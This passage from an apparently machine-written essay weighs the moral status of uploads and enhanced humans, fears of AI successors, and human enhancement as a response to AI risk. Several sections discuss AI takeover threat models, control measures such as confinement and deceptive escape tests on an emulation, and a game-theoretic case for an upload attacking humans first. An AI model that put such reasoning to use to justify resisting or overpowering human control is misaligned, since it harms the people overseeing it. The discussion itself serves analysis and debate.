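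The difference grows if there are several unmodified people in the building. On Buchanan's view, the firefighter should save two of them before one enhanced person. If the gap in status were as large as the one between people and cats, the firefighter might have to leave a dozen unmodified people to save one post-person.

McMahan's view falls in between. He discusses killing rather than rescue, and supposes for the sake of argument that we may kill one innocent person if that is the only way to save a thousand others. It might then be permissible to kill one ordinary person to save 900 or 950 of the superior beings, while killing one of them might require saving 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000. If the same ratios applied to the fire, the superior being would count for between one and two of us. The firefighter should then save it before the brother alone, but save three unmodified people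 before it.

Agar worries less about emergencies, which are rare, than about opportunities to benefit post-persons by harming us. People perform painful and lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, but don't allow such experiments on people, however useful they would be. Nor would they give a monkey an expensive new treatment for Parkinson's disease while human patients were still waiting. Agar thinks we may be protected from such experiments because we currently have the highest moral status of anyone involved. If so, we would lose that protection once post-persons existed. They might also find us excellent experimental subjects, because they would be descended from us and could have similar diseases. In Agar's view, post-persons would do nothing wrong by experimenting on us, and the mistake would be to create them, which nobody has a duty to do.

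Our protection probably doesn't depend on our being the most capable beings. It seems wrong to experiment on a man against his will because he has plans and can object, and he would still have those plans if someone cleverer were born. By McMahan's numbers, sacrificing the brother could be justified only if it saved at least 900 superior beings, so he would still have far more protection than a monkey. But if Agar is right that the gaps between levels of moral status are always large, those numbers overstate our protection.

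*The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (Douglas 2012) accepts that post-persons are possible but denies that creating them would be wrong. Agar assumes that post-persons would always behave rightly, but his evidence is how people treat animals, and people often treat animals wrongly. If we had done to monkeys only what morality permits, and had compensated them as it requires, monkeys might be no worse off for our existence.

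Douglas also argues that the good lives of post-persons could outweigh the harm to us. He imagines a world that contains animals but no people, and an observer who could add people. The people would have rich lives but make the animals' lives worse, and it isn't clear that adding them would be wrong. *Is Agar biased against ‘post-persons’?* (2013) similarly argues that Agar's reasoning favours ordinary persons.

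Douglas's point about the evidence is a good reason to think that post-persons might treat us better than Agar expects. But his point about outweighing gives the brother no reason to be less afraid, because a fear can be fitting even if the harm would be justified. A monkey that could follow the argument might agree that the world is better with people in it and still be terrified of the laboratory.

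### Equal status and stronger claims

Successors' interests could also outweigh the brother's even if their moral status were no higher. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. A mind running on a computer, whether an upload or an AI, might need very few resources, fit a thousand years of experience into one year, or feel pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce. In one of the paper's examples, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds running for a year, which is 120 times as much life. In a shortage, it would be hard to justify giving that energy to the human.

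Suppose Buchanan is right about status, but the other victim in the rescue is an upload that would otherwise enjoy another ten thousand years of experience. The upload seems to have more to lose. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) similarly argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that we might give a life-saving treatment to a younger patient who would benefit more, while regarding an older one as an equal. But if the upload had saved a copy of itself that morning, and being restored from a copy counts as survival, it would lose only a few hours, and the firefighter should save the brother.

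Shulman and Bostrom also list rapid copying as a way for digital minds to become super-beneficiaries. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this confuses a single being whose interests outweigh ours with many beings whose combined interests do. The distinction matters in practice because a limit on copying would not address the claims of a single upload who stood to lose ten thousand years of life.

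For unmodified people, being outnumbered looks like a more immediate problem than living alongside individuals with a vastly greater capacity for welfare. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025, asking them to assume that the first conscious computer system would be an AI built by 2040. The median estimate was that such systems would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years. Most participants doubted that individuals with over a thousand times a human's capacity would contribute much to the total within ten years. These are guesses from people who probably take digital minds more seriously than most experts do. They also concern AI more than uploads, so the minds that outnumber unmodified people may not be human successors at all.

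### A village with one upload

In a hypothetical village of 100 people, a fund pays out $100,000 a month in equal shares, so everyone gets $1,000. An unmodified villager needs $800 a month to live, and an upload needs $10. One woman uploads herself and makes 900 copies. There are now 901 uploads and 99 unmodified people, and each gets $100 a month. The unmodified villagers can't live on that, while the uploads have ten times what they need. The uploads also have 901 of the 1,000 votes, so the unmodified villagers can't change the rules without their support.

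Sharing the money according to benefit would be even worse for the brother, because the $800 that keeps him alive for a month could support 80 uploads. Nobody in the village has cheated, and nobody has higher status than anyone else.

*3. Uploading* proposes a rule called "One Upload, One Vote", under which all the copies of a person share what the original person had. The 901 uploads would have one vote between them, so the woman could no longer win an election by copying herself. They would also share a single income of $1,000, which would pay for 100 of them. The other 801 would have to earn a living or go without.

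But the essay also divides the original person's human rights and moral worth among the copies, which seems wrong, because a right not to be tortured can't be split 901 ways as a vote can. Shulman and Bostrom defend the principle that two beings who work in the same way and have the same experiences have the same moral status, however they came into existence. Each copy would then matter as much as the woman did. The law still needn't treat them identically in every respect. Bostrom and Shulman suggest, for instance, that it might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to remove the incentive for making them.

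It would be better to set limits before the copies exist. Shulman and Bostrom ask what we would do if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would surely restrict this, and they could apply similar restrictions to uploads without treating uploads as inferior. They could require anyone who creates a new mind to put up enough money to meet its needs. If the woman had to set aside a year's living costs for each copy, her 900 copies would cost her $108,000.

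Rules about copies also leave a loophole, because a company could build 900 slightly different minds that all supported its favourite policy, and none would be a copy of an existing voter. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, we must either regulate the creation of such minds or change the rule of one person, one vote.

### Which protections would help

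Equal basic rights, such as the right not to be killed or enslaved, protect people from being wronged if somebody can enforce them. *3. Uploading* calls for a legal system run by trustworthy AI at least twice as intelligent as the smartest upload. The same rights should protect successors, who would be more dangerous to us if they had reason to fear us. Annas and colleagues feared that ordinary people might attack them first, and the experts in Caviola and Saad's survey expected only limited public support for giving digital minds full civil rights.

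Equal rights to votes and income are different, because they ruined the unmodified villagers. Shared votes, limits on copying and a guaranteed minimum for unmodified people would help. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. If total wealth grew to a million times today's, that 0.01% would be a hundred times everything people own now. The later *Propositions* suggest that existing humanity might control about 10%.

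Such a bargain would be hard to keep once humans were a tiny minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold it, though they recognise that designing someone's preferences to secure their consent may be objectionable. Doing this to an upload would be more objectionable, because she would already have a real person's preferences and engineers would have to overwrite them.

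Limiting the number of post-persons wouldn't protect the brother, since even one might have a higher status than he does. Agar's solution is never to create one. A promise might also help. If people had to swear never to sacrifice anyone unmodified before becoming post-persons, the brother would have a claim on them that didn't depend on his status, much as we think we should keep a promise to someone who has died even if breaking it would do slightly more good. But he would still need some way to make them keep the promise.

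## Is it prejudice to fear successors because they are different?

Suppose the sister has been an upload for five years and has treated everyone well. She visits her brother in a robot body, but he still won't leave her alone with his children. When he asks himself why, he can't point to anything she has done. He just feels that she is no longer one of us. He wonders whether he is any better than the many people who have felt the same way about foreigners.

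### The charge

Hanson thinks that much of our fear of AI is prejudice against beings who are different from us. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he calls it "othering", which means marking out a group for suspicion, exclusion or domination. He is writing about fear of AI, but the charge applies more strongly to fear of uploads, which he considers far more human than other kinds of AI.

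Our descendants would differ from us even if nobody built an AI or modified a brain. A medieval bishop would be appalled by how most Europeans live now, but few of us wish he could have prevented it. New generations also take over their parents' positions, and Hanson thinks some might seize their parents' property by force. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, he asks why we should worry about this more with AI descendants than with biological ones.

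Hanson's answer is that people feel loyal to humans and see AI as the rival side. He had invited people with a wide range of views to discuss the risks of AI, which led to more than a dozen conversations. He noticed that those who felt most loyal to humans also tended to think that AIs would be selfish, deceptive, similar to one another and good at conspiring, and that AIs' experiences would matter less. He thinks these opinions would be unlikely to occur together so often unless partiality was causing them.

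Hanson didn't measure any of this, and he admits that seeing differences can also cause the partiality. Good evidence that AIs would deceive us might make someone feel more loyal to humans. But evidence of deceit wouldn't be evidence that AIs feel nothing, so people who move easily from the first belief to the second may well be biased.

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson traces the bias to evolution, which taught us to fear strange and powerful rivals. But he argues that AIs will be our descendants, because we are passing on to them our laughter, friendship, art and law. Natural selection doesn't favour fighting one's own descendants. He compares people who fear AI to someone who won't let anyone leave Earth, in case people in space one day outnumber those on Earth and kill them. Those people in space don't exist yet, and they would be our descendants as much as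 future people on Earth would.

This might explain the fear, but it isn't a reason to give it up. Natural selection doesn't favour contraception either, and people use it anyway. Hanson concedes that some hostility might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. The brother is in a similar position, since he expects his children and grandchildren to stay unmodified.

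Other critics call a preference for humans speciesism. According to *Science and Speciesism*, the philosopher Peter Singer took the word from Richard Ryder and defined it as a bias in favour of one's own species. At Musk's birthday party in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life forms. Musk replied that he was pro-human, according to an account quoted in Astral Codex Ten.

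### Taking our own side

The philosopher Bernard Williams defends a preference for humans in *The Human Prejudice*. He argues that humans unsurprisingly matter more to us, and that we can favour them without claiming anything more. Critics often assume that anyone who favours humans must believe we matter more to the universe, but Williams thinks nothing matters to the universe.

He also thinks the preference works differently from racism. When racists had to justify themselves, they made false claims, such as that black people were less intelligent. We don't need any such claim to favor humans. If we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first asking how clever or self-aware they are.

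Williams imagines benevolent aliens much better than us at running peaceful societies. They offer to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our culture. Some humans would collaborate on principle, while others would resist under the slogan "Defend humanity". Williams thinks the resisters would be appealing to a loyalty we already have. The aliens might even conclude that the universe would be better without us, and people who had given up that loyalty might have to agree. Williams thinks the only question left then would be "Which side are you on?"

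*Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of lecture notes, objects that critics of speciesism don't need to take the universe's point of view. A human can decide, from a human point of view, that other creatures matter just as much. This objection seems right. Williams makes a good case that loyalty to our species is intelligible, but not that everyone must share it or that it should outweigh other concerns. He admits that group loyalty often comes with violence and lies about outsiders.

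We don't need loyalty to our species to justify defending ourselves. Scott Alexander imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources, and bets that even Page would side with the humans. He points out that it would be strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He argues that people have rights to life, liberty and property, which would equally justify resisting human invaders.

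It is also unclear whom loyalty to humans would exclude. *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (Patrone, 2013) brings Williams into the dispute over genetic enhancement. But a woman whose parents chose her embryo for its genes is as human as anyone else, so loyalty to humans includes her. The uploaded sister isn't a human animal, but she remembers being one and could say that she is on our side too.

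She could also argue with her brother, which makes her unlike the animals in the usual debate about speciesism. Williams says the only question about other animals is how we should treat them, because they can't answer back. A white man who thought this was the only question about women or people of colour would already be prejudiced. The brother would make a similar mistake if he decided what to do about uploads without listening to any of them.

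Feeling more loyal to one group isn't evidence that another is dangerous. A father who saves his own daughter from a fire before his neighbour's isn't prejudiced, but he would be if he concluded that the neighbour's daughter was probably a thief. Similarly, someone can care more about unmodified people than about uploads, but that preference isn't evidence about whether uploads will hurt anyone.

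### What successors are and what they might do

In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith answers Hanson with the example of Bob, who differs from most of us in that he likes to murder people. If Bob gained a lot of power, it would be reasonable to fear and try to control him. Hanson's charge of prejudice therefore depends on whether the beings we fear are no more dangerous than ordinary future humans.

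Hanson thinks that law and competition would keep successors peaceful. In Quillette, he points out that working adults could kill all the retired people and take their savings. He thinks the main reasons they don't are fear of punishment, fear of social disapproval, and the risk that anyone who joined such a plot might be the next victim. Carlsmith doubts that laws would still protect us from AIs that held most of the military power. The same doubt applies to uploads. If unmodified people became as dependent as the retired people in Hanson's example, and had no police force able to arrest an upload, they would have good reason to be afraid even if the uploads seemed familiar.

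Carlsmith also considers the argument that we shouldn't fix our successors' values, since we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix ours. But almost everyone is glad that nobody steered history toward producing someone else in their place. A future society devoted to causing suffering would be glad we hadn't interfered, but that gives us no reason to let it come about. It would be more relevant if the Greeks would have approved of our values on reflection, but Hanson can't rely on this, because he thinks reason has only modestly influenced how values change.

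Carlsmith also worries that fear of different values could be used to justify violence. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, he separates the worry that AIs will kill people and steal from them from the worry that they will simply want different things. He imagines a group of humans who are kind, honest and law-abiding, but who spend their money on paperclips. Their work makes everyone else richer too, and they eventually become the most powerful group on Earth. They would use most of the universe's resources for paperclips, which Carlsmith thinks would be a catastrophic waste. Yet he doesn't think this would justify treating them like an invading army. If we let differences in values justify violence, we will get either more violence or a world in which everyone has to want the same things.

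The example assumes everyone else keeps their rights and plenty of property. That assumption fails in the village where one woman's 900 copies outvoted the unmodified residents, even though nobody broke a law. The residents could fairly have changed the rules beforehand, but they wouldn't have been entitled to attack the uploads.

### Would replacement be a loss?

If successors were conscious and flourished, it might seem selfish to want unmodified humans to continue. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that we should arrange our own extinction once we can create artificial beings with much better lives.

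Shiller starts from the idea that it would be wrong to greatly harm future generations for a small benefit to ourselves. This seems true even when our choice affects who is born, as climate policy probably does. Shiller then argues that we have a similar reason to greatly benefit future generations at a small cost to ourselves. If different choices lead to different people being born, we can't make any particular future person better or worse off, so we can only compare how good the lives would be. Shiller assumes that artificial beings could love, write novels and feel joy without our cruelty or our diseases, and that they would use fewer resources. Shiller concludes that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

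Under Shiller's proposal, people could have fewer children in each generation, and the last humans would have artificial companions. The proposal doesn't call for force or suicide, and anyone who still wanted a biological child would be free to have one.

Shiller considers improving humans instead, but thinks it would be easier to start from scratch and that human bodies need too much food and land. Uploads wouldn't need farmland, but they would inherit our flaws, so Shiller's argument would probably favour replacing them too. Someone who welcomes uploads because they would keep something human in the world can't rely on that argument.

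Shiller regards our attachment to our own species as a bias, like favouring one's own race or sex. But a Welsh speaker can want Welsh to survive without thinking it better than Spanish or being prejudiced against Spanish speakers, and it wouldn't console her if linguists designed a better language. If billions of people cared about humanity in this way, its end would be a great loss to them, and Shiller's principle applies only when the sacrifice is comparatively small. Shiller could reply that the benefits would last for countless generations, but by that reasoning almost any sacrifice would seem small.

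Another objection is that we would leave our projects unfinished. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Future Generations*, the philosopher Agnes Callard says that learning no more people would ever be born would horrify her more than imagining her own death. She and Hanson discuss Samuel Scheffler's idea that knowing we were the last generation would sap our energy for most of what we do. But successors could continue many of our projects. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that they could make our lives more meaningful by giving us a "collective afterlife", in which human-like lives go on after ours. An upload could finish a history of Wales, and a human successor might remember why anyone wanted to write one. But successors couldn't finish the work of a doctor who hoped that fewer children would be born with heart defects, because no more children would be born.

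Lack of consent is a more serious problem. It matters most for people who are already alive and want to carry on as they are. Future people can't consent to replacement, but nobody consents to being born. If a village school has forty pupils and the families of thirty-five upload, the school closes, and the families of the other five have to move away or upload too. Nobody has forced them, but they no longer have the life they chose. Shiller suggests that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities for the sake of diversity, but that wouldn't help anyone who wanted to go on living in an ordinary town.

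Torres asks who would make these decisions. In May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them". Torres contrasts this with Altman's earlier enthusiasm for merging with AI, and asks who would own the computers that ran the uploads and who would be allowed to upload. Torres is sure that billionaires would keep everybody else out. That is too confident, because a company that sold uploading would want customers. But if Torres is right, most people would never become uploads, and other people's uploads would displace them without their consent.

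Torres also predicts that uploads would share memories so easily that they would merge into a single hive mind. People can already share their diaries, and most don't, so this doesn't seem inevitable. But a merger would matter if it happened. Alexander would be more willing to accept AI successors if they were distinct individuals, as well as conscious and interested in art and science, and if they didn't replace us by force.

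Even if successors met all these conditions, something many people reasonably value would be gone, and dreading that loss isn't prejudice. But if everyone had freely chosen to upload, nobody would have been wronged, and the brother's sadness about the end of biological humanity wouldn't entitle him to stop his sister from uploading.

### What do fearful people owe successors?

The sister's decision to upload is mainly her own business. Carlsmith uses the term "meddling" for preferences about what other people do with what is properly theirs. If I hate my neighbour's stamp collection, that doesn't entitle me to confiscate it. Similarly, widespread disgust at uploading wouldn't be a good enough reason to ban it.

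Her freedom has limits, because some changes affect other people. If she removed her capacity for remorse, a court could refuse to employ her as a judge. Sports bodies ban steroids only for athletes, and governments could likewise restrict some modifications only for people who want certain kinds of power. She also couldn't do whatever she liked to her copies, because they would have interests of their own.

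How far we may shape successors' motives is a harder question. Hanson points out in *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* that we teach our children when they are young but let them change their culture as adults. He thinks keeping digital minds servile and forbidding their culture to depart from ours "looks a lot like slavery".

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) illustrates the problem with Emma, an imaginary brain emulation that a company builds from scans of thousands of volunteers. She isn't an upload, because she doesn't copy any one person. To make sure that Emma is safe, the company tricks her into thinking she has escaped and watches what she does. If she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again. It makes her feel fear or anxiety when she has forbidden thoughts, until the thoughts stop. It also gives her an aversion to reflecting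 on her own values. One stage lasts about ten million years for her and just under two years in the outside world.

We would consider it monstrous to do this to a human. Yet each step has a safety purpose, and releasing an emulation without testing it could be disastrous. Bradley and Saad think we should delay creating such beings until we can make them safe without mistreating them, which they consider very difficult but not impossible.

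Some ways of influencing motives avoid the problem. In *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith distinguishes creating Bob instead of Alice from brainwashing Alice to make her like Bob. Parents who chose an embryo likely to become a kind person wouldn't be changing anyone's mind. A company could upload only volunteers with a long record of treating people well, rather than uploading anyone and editing out their cruelty. This wouldn't stop successors from changing later, but it would make them safer at the start without doing to them what the company does to Emma.

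Harsh treatment could also create the danger it is meant to prevent. Suppose an upload values peace with humans at 10, attacking first at 6 and being attacked at 0. If it thinks there is a probability *p* that humans will attack, it does better to keep the peace only if

10(1 − *p*) > 6,

which means that *p* must be below 40%. If a campaign to delete all uploads raised its estimate from 30% to 50%, it would now do better to attack, even though it still liked peace best. Humans who reasoned in the same way might then attack because they expected the upload to.

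Hanson thinks the main danger of an AI revolt would come from our refusing to free AIs because we fear them. He argues that freeing them would cost little, because he expects wages so low that owning them would hardly be profitable. Uncanny Magazine's *Please Be Kind to the Singularity* compares the way we talk about machine minds to the way Thomas Jefferson defended slavery by likening it to holding a wolf by the ears. Slaveholders had good reason to fear revenge, but only because they were enslaving people, and they used that fear to justify continuing to do so.

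But kindness doesn't always work. Carlsmith recalls Timothy Treadwell, who tried to be gentle with wild bears and was eaten by one. In the example above, reassurance works because the upload prefers peace. If the upload valued conquest at 12, nothing humans said would make peace its best option, and humans would need some way to defend themselves.

### Telling caution from prejudice

Carlsmith suggests imagining conscious humans in place of the AIs we fear and seeing whether they still seem like enemies. The brother could test himself in a similar way by imagining an unmodified person with the same record, abilities and opportunities to do harm as the successor, and asking whether he would treat that person the same way. He could also ask what evidence would change his mind. If he would trust the unmodified person but not the successor, or if no evidence about the successor could reassure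 him, he is probably prejudiced.

His sister runs at normal human speed, has no copies and has behaved well for five years. He would happily leave his children with an unmodified aunt who had the same record. He might reasonably worry that his sister could edit her own motives, which an ordinary aunt can't do. But if independent engineers checked her regularly and found no such changes, that should reassure him. If it doesn't, and his only objection is that she is made of chips, he is treating her unfairly.

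Suppose an upload the brother has never met asks to run his city's power grid. It thinks a thousand times faster than any human, has ten thousand copies, and won't let anyone inspect the changes it makes to itself. Few people would let an unmodified man run the grid if he had ten thousand loyal twins and refused all inspections, even if he had never broken a law. The brother would be right to vote against the upload, and his vote wouldn't be prejudiced if he would reconsider after inspections and a trial in which engineers could take back control. But he would go too far if he demanded that the city delete the upload for asking.

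## Are modified humans safer successors than machines, and what precautions make sense?

If the city turned down the upload that wanted to run its power grid, it would probably give the job to an AI instead. The brother might be afraid of both, but voting against the upload would protect him only if the AI was safer. He can't keep the world as it is now unless people stop developing AI.

The main argument for modified humans is that they start with human motives. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 analysis, gives two reasons to doubt that this makes uploads safer than AI. First, developers can see much more of what happens inside an AI than inside a brain, and they will have put far more work into training and testing the AI. Second, small chemical differences can change a person's character, as happens with some antidepressants, so an upload might be "effectively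 drunk or insane" if engineers got the rules by which neurons learn slightly wrong.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because engineers could record everything inside an upload too, although they would have less practice at interpreting it. The second is a good reason to distrust a flawed upload, but it doesn't apply to a woman whose parents chose her embryo for its genes, since her brain would grow in the usual way. She looks safer than a machine with the same power, because nobody can yet reliably give a machine good aims. An upload looks safer only if the copy is accurate and the original person was decent, and a merged system can't be much safer than the AI inside it.

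### Enhancing humans first

In 2023 Yudkowsky suggested making people more intelligent as a way out of the danger from AI. Under this plan, as tsvibt explains in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), the world would first delay powerful AI, and much cleverer people would then use the time to work out how to make it safe.

tsvibt, who works on raising human intelligence, adds several arguments. Making people stupider presumably wouldn't reduce the risk from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest one. So making people cleverer probably reduces the risk. Good outcomes also take more insight than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but it takes a lot of knowledge to cure him by doing so. And if a mistake with powerful AI killed everyone, nobody could learn from it, so people would have to get it right by thinking rather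 than by trial and error. Cleverer AI developers might also see the danger sooner. If millions of brilliant people were already curing diseases, there would be less reason to build a risky machine to do it.

*HIA and X-risk part 2* collects arguments that enhancing human intelligence could increase risk. Laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, so the present level of intelligence might be unusually safe. Smarter people would also speed up AI development, along with everything else. Suppose that making AI safe would take 30 more years at the present pace and building dangerous AI would take 20. If enhanced researchers doubled the speed of both, safety would take 15 years and dangerous AI only 10, so dangerous AI would still come first. For safety to come first, enhancement would have to speed up safety research more than one and a half times as much as AI development.

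Enhancing human intelligence might speed up AI development more than it helps safety research. AI developers can run many experiments at once and quickly see what works, and companies pay them very well. Safety research has fewer useful experiments and depends more on patience and judgement. Regulation might benefit even less, because it depends on persuading voters and politicians, most of whom are already alive and would not be enhanced. The first enhanced people might also form a close group that shared the same mistakes, and they might be impressive enough to persuade everyone else to let them build AI.

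tsvibt's answer to the danger of concentrated power is to make enhancement widely available, so that the decent majority can restrain the rest. But if harm takes less skill than help, as the surgeon example suggests, a few reckless people might do damage that a much larger number of equally clever people couldn't prevent. The other objections are much weaker if a ban on developing powerful AI is already in force, because there would be less AI research for clever people to speed up. They wouldn't disappear, since governments can find a huge data centre but can't easily find someone working out a new theory at home.

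### Does intelligence bring good sense?

A reader of part 2 made a more basic objection. The reader estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and pointed out that almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. Ten years ago they might never have thought about it, but that is no longer a good explanation. The reader concluded that intelligence does surprisingly little to improve "strategic competence", the ability to recognise which problems matter most and act on them. If so, enhancement could give humanity harder problems without making it better at choosing which to work on.

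The reply was that raising intelligence would probably still be very valuable, but it would also be worth finding ways to improve other traits, for example through good parenting.

The reader's observation doesn't show that intelligence and strategic competence are unrelated. Suppose 5,000 people work on the risks of AI and 1,000 of them are among the 11 million very clever people. Then about one in 11,000 very clever people works on the problem, compared with about one in two million of everybody else. Very clever people would be far more likely than others to work on it, even though almost none of them did. But these numbers are discouraging for anyone who wants to enhance humans first, because doubling the number of very clever people would add only about a thousand researchers to the field and might add many more to AI development.

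### Partial brain emulations

Research on uploads might be dangerous even if uploads would be good to have. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a recent essay, accepts that a faithful upload would probably be worth the risk, because an uploaded person who could improve their own mind might be able to stop AI from killing everyone. But long before researchers could copy a whole person, they would have partial brain emulations, which reproduce some of what makes brains intelligent. These might include an accurate simulation of how a single neuron changes over weeks, or a simulated piece of cortex that learns as living cortex does.

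AI developers could take such a piece, enlarge it and train it to do whatever they wanted, leaving out the parts of the brain that make people care about each other. The essay therefore says that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be "quite bad", and that a research programme that makes any progress is much more likely to end up in that range than to finish. Secrecy wouldn't help much, because the work would take many people many years. Some companies are already studying brains for ideas to use in AI. According to the essay, one of them, Flourish, has $500 million in funding, and one of its neuroscientists wants to support the discovery of the brain's "core algorithm".

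One reader objected that AI companies are making rapid progress without any help from brains. The essay's author replied that an upload could rescue people from AI only if it could do something that AI couldn't. Its makers would then have put that ability into a computer for the first time, and AI developers could copy it. This reply assumes that uploads would be useful only for their ability, but an upload might instead be useful because people could trust it, even if an AI could do all the same things.

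Another reader defended wiring maps of the brain, as Byrnes had done in 2023. Scientists have already studied the cortex so thoroughly that a complete map of it would teach AI developers little more. They know much less about the deeper structures behind loneliness and compassion, which contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons. Researchers carefully describe about ten of these groups a year, so describing them all at that rate would take centuries. A map could show them which groups to study first, and what they learned might help engineers give an AI kinder motives. The essay's author is sympathetic to this exception but doubts that anyone can reliably tell safe research from dangerous research.

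*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that spending $100 million on brain emulation would bring powerful AI forward by only about a day on average. The estimate doesn't refute the essay, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing AI forward by three years also averages about a day. But it suggests that the danger is small unless the research succeeds far beyond expectations. The essay's argument seems to be a better reason for being careful about studying how the cortex learns than for stopping brain mapping.

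### When uploads would be most dangerous

The danger from uploads probably depends on which technologies come before them, as Eckersley and Sandberg concluded in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014). They thought uploads would be safer if they came sooner, because computers would be slower and the effects more gradual. They also thought, less confidently, that it might be safer to scan brains before scientists fully understood them. If laboratories already had scans of many people when somebody discovered how to run them, many different uploads could start at once, so the first uploads wouldn't all be copies of one person.

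Computers have become much faster since 2014, but the first uploads would still be slow. According to the 2026 analysis, one upload would need about 20,000 AI chips, cost about $40,000 an hour, and run at most about five times as fast as a person. Many of these arguments assume uploads that think a thousand times faster than people, which would need quite different hardware. All the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 uploads. If the supply doubled every year for ten years, it could run about two million, so Eckersley and Sandberg's point about timing still matters.

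Eckersley and Sandberg's other main concern was computer security. If owners can keep control of their computers, uploads look comparatively safe, and sharing the technology openly would make them safer. If computers are easy for others to take over, uploads could destabilise world politics, and openness might make this worse. They tentatively favoured openness. That now looks harder to defend, because AI systems are becoming good at breaking into computers. Even if every computer were secure, open research would also give AI developers every partial emulation produced along the way.

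### What a 2015 survey hoped for

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) reviewed proposals for dealing with dangerous AI and listed merging with machines among the five most promising approaches for the medium term. The others were regulation, confining AI, building AI that only answers questions, and giving AI motives that make it easier to control. The argument for merging was that growing AI ability wouldn't be a problem if people could keep up with it.

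They also described serious difficulties. Enhanced people would find it easier to invent dangerous technologies, so their morals might need to be improved as well as their intelligence. A brain extension built like the brain itself might leave someone's values intact, but connecting a brain to a very different program might not. Kurzweil, who supports merging, thought that connecting brains to computers would keep people level with AI for only a couple of extra decades.

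Sotala and Yampolskiy considered it unclear whether uploading could arrive before powerful AI. An upload might have to reproduce a brain in great detail, whereas engineers could design an AI that needed less computing. They also noted that uploads who protected people from AI would be useful even if they weren't conscious or weren't the same people as the originals. This wouldn't comfort someone who fears that the scan would kill her, but it might matter to the people around her.

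AI has moved far ahead of implants and brain emulation since 2015, so merging and uploading now look less promising. According to the 2026 analysis, even if an AI able to take over the research arrived tomorrow, a human upload would take about six months if almost everything went well, and more likely over a year. Growing neurons for experiments and testing the method on mice would take months however clever the AI was.

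### Will AI come too soon?

Modified humans seem likely to arrive too late to protect anyone from AI. A comment on part 2 estimates that scientists with $200 million to $1 billion in funding might develop powerful genetic enhancement within five to ten years. A child born at the end of that time would turn twenty between 2051 and 2056. *FAQ*, a 2026 essay replying to this objection, concedes that genetic enhancement is "almost totally useless" if AI able to take over the world arrives within 15 years.

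The essay's main reply is that nobody should be that sure of the date. If there is a 5% chance each year that such AI arrives, the chance that it hasn't arrived after *n* years is 0.95ⁿ. Suppose that enhanced people would eventually make the world safe, and that working on enhancement now would let them do so in 40 years instead of 50. That reduces the risk of disaster by

0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 5 percentage points.

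With a 10% chance each year, the gain is still about one percentage point, which would be an enormous benefit.

The gain depends heavily on the yearly chance. At 30%, it is less than one in a million. Someone who thinks AI will probably arrive within a couple of years might still give a 10% chance to a long delay with a yearly chance of 5%. For that person, the gain would be about half a percentage point, nearly all of it from the possibility of delay. The essay argues that today's AI mostly copies skills from human writing and lacks the general ability to work out new things. This is a weak reason to expect a delay, because AI systems now produce strong technical results of their own.

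A better reply is that people may deliberately stop developing AI and would then need a way to use the time. A thirty-year ban might only postpone the same disaster if no one makes progress on a lasting solution. Enhanced people might find a way to make AI safe or to keep the ban in force longer. Yudkowsky's suggestion also started from a delay.

Faster methods would help, but according to the essay, enhancing adults probably wouldn't be faster than choosing genes. Scientists can learn which genes matter by studying living people. But testing whether an operation makes an adult cleverer might take a year for each result, and scientists would probably need many rounds of experiments.

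Uploads depend on a delay even more. The 2026 analysis assumes that the world has banned further AI development, that uploads would take another *T* months to build, and that the ban has a chance *h* of collapsing each month. Finishing Δ months sooner raises the chance that uploads arrive in time by roughly

*h*Δ*e*^(−*hT*).

The gain is largest when *h* = 1/*T*. With a much stronger ban, the uploads would arrive in time anyway, and a much weaker ban would collapse before they were ready. If *T* = 12 and a $100 million investment saves 0.3 months, the gain is at most about 0.9 percentage points. According to the analysis, the expected gain in practice is about 0.3 points, and there is only about a 1% chance that uploads would be useful and the world would agree to such a ban.

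### Precautions and where they fail

People who fear AI have little reason to rush enhancement, even though they may feel there is no time to be careful. If modified humans will probably arrive too late to help with the first powerful AI, rushing would achieve little. If a ban on AI delays it long enough for them to help, there will also be time to take precautions.

Small, reversible steps guard against side effects. If a memory drug made a woman colder toward her family, she could stop taking it. But nobody can undo the choice of an embryo after the child is born, or restore a brain destroyed by scanning. Careful testing is also slow and expensive. If an upload ran at five times human speed, engineers would need 73 days to observe one year of its life, and at $40,000 an hour the computers would cost about $70 million. A company with impatient investors might test the upload for a week and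 miss changes that took months to appear.

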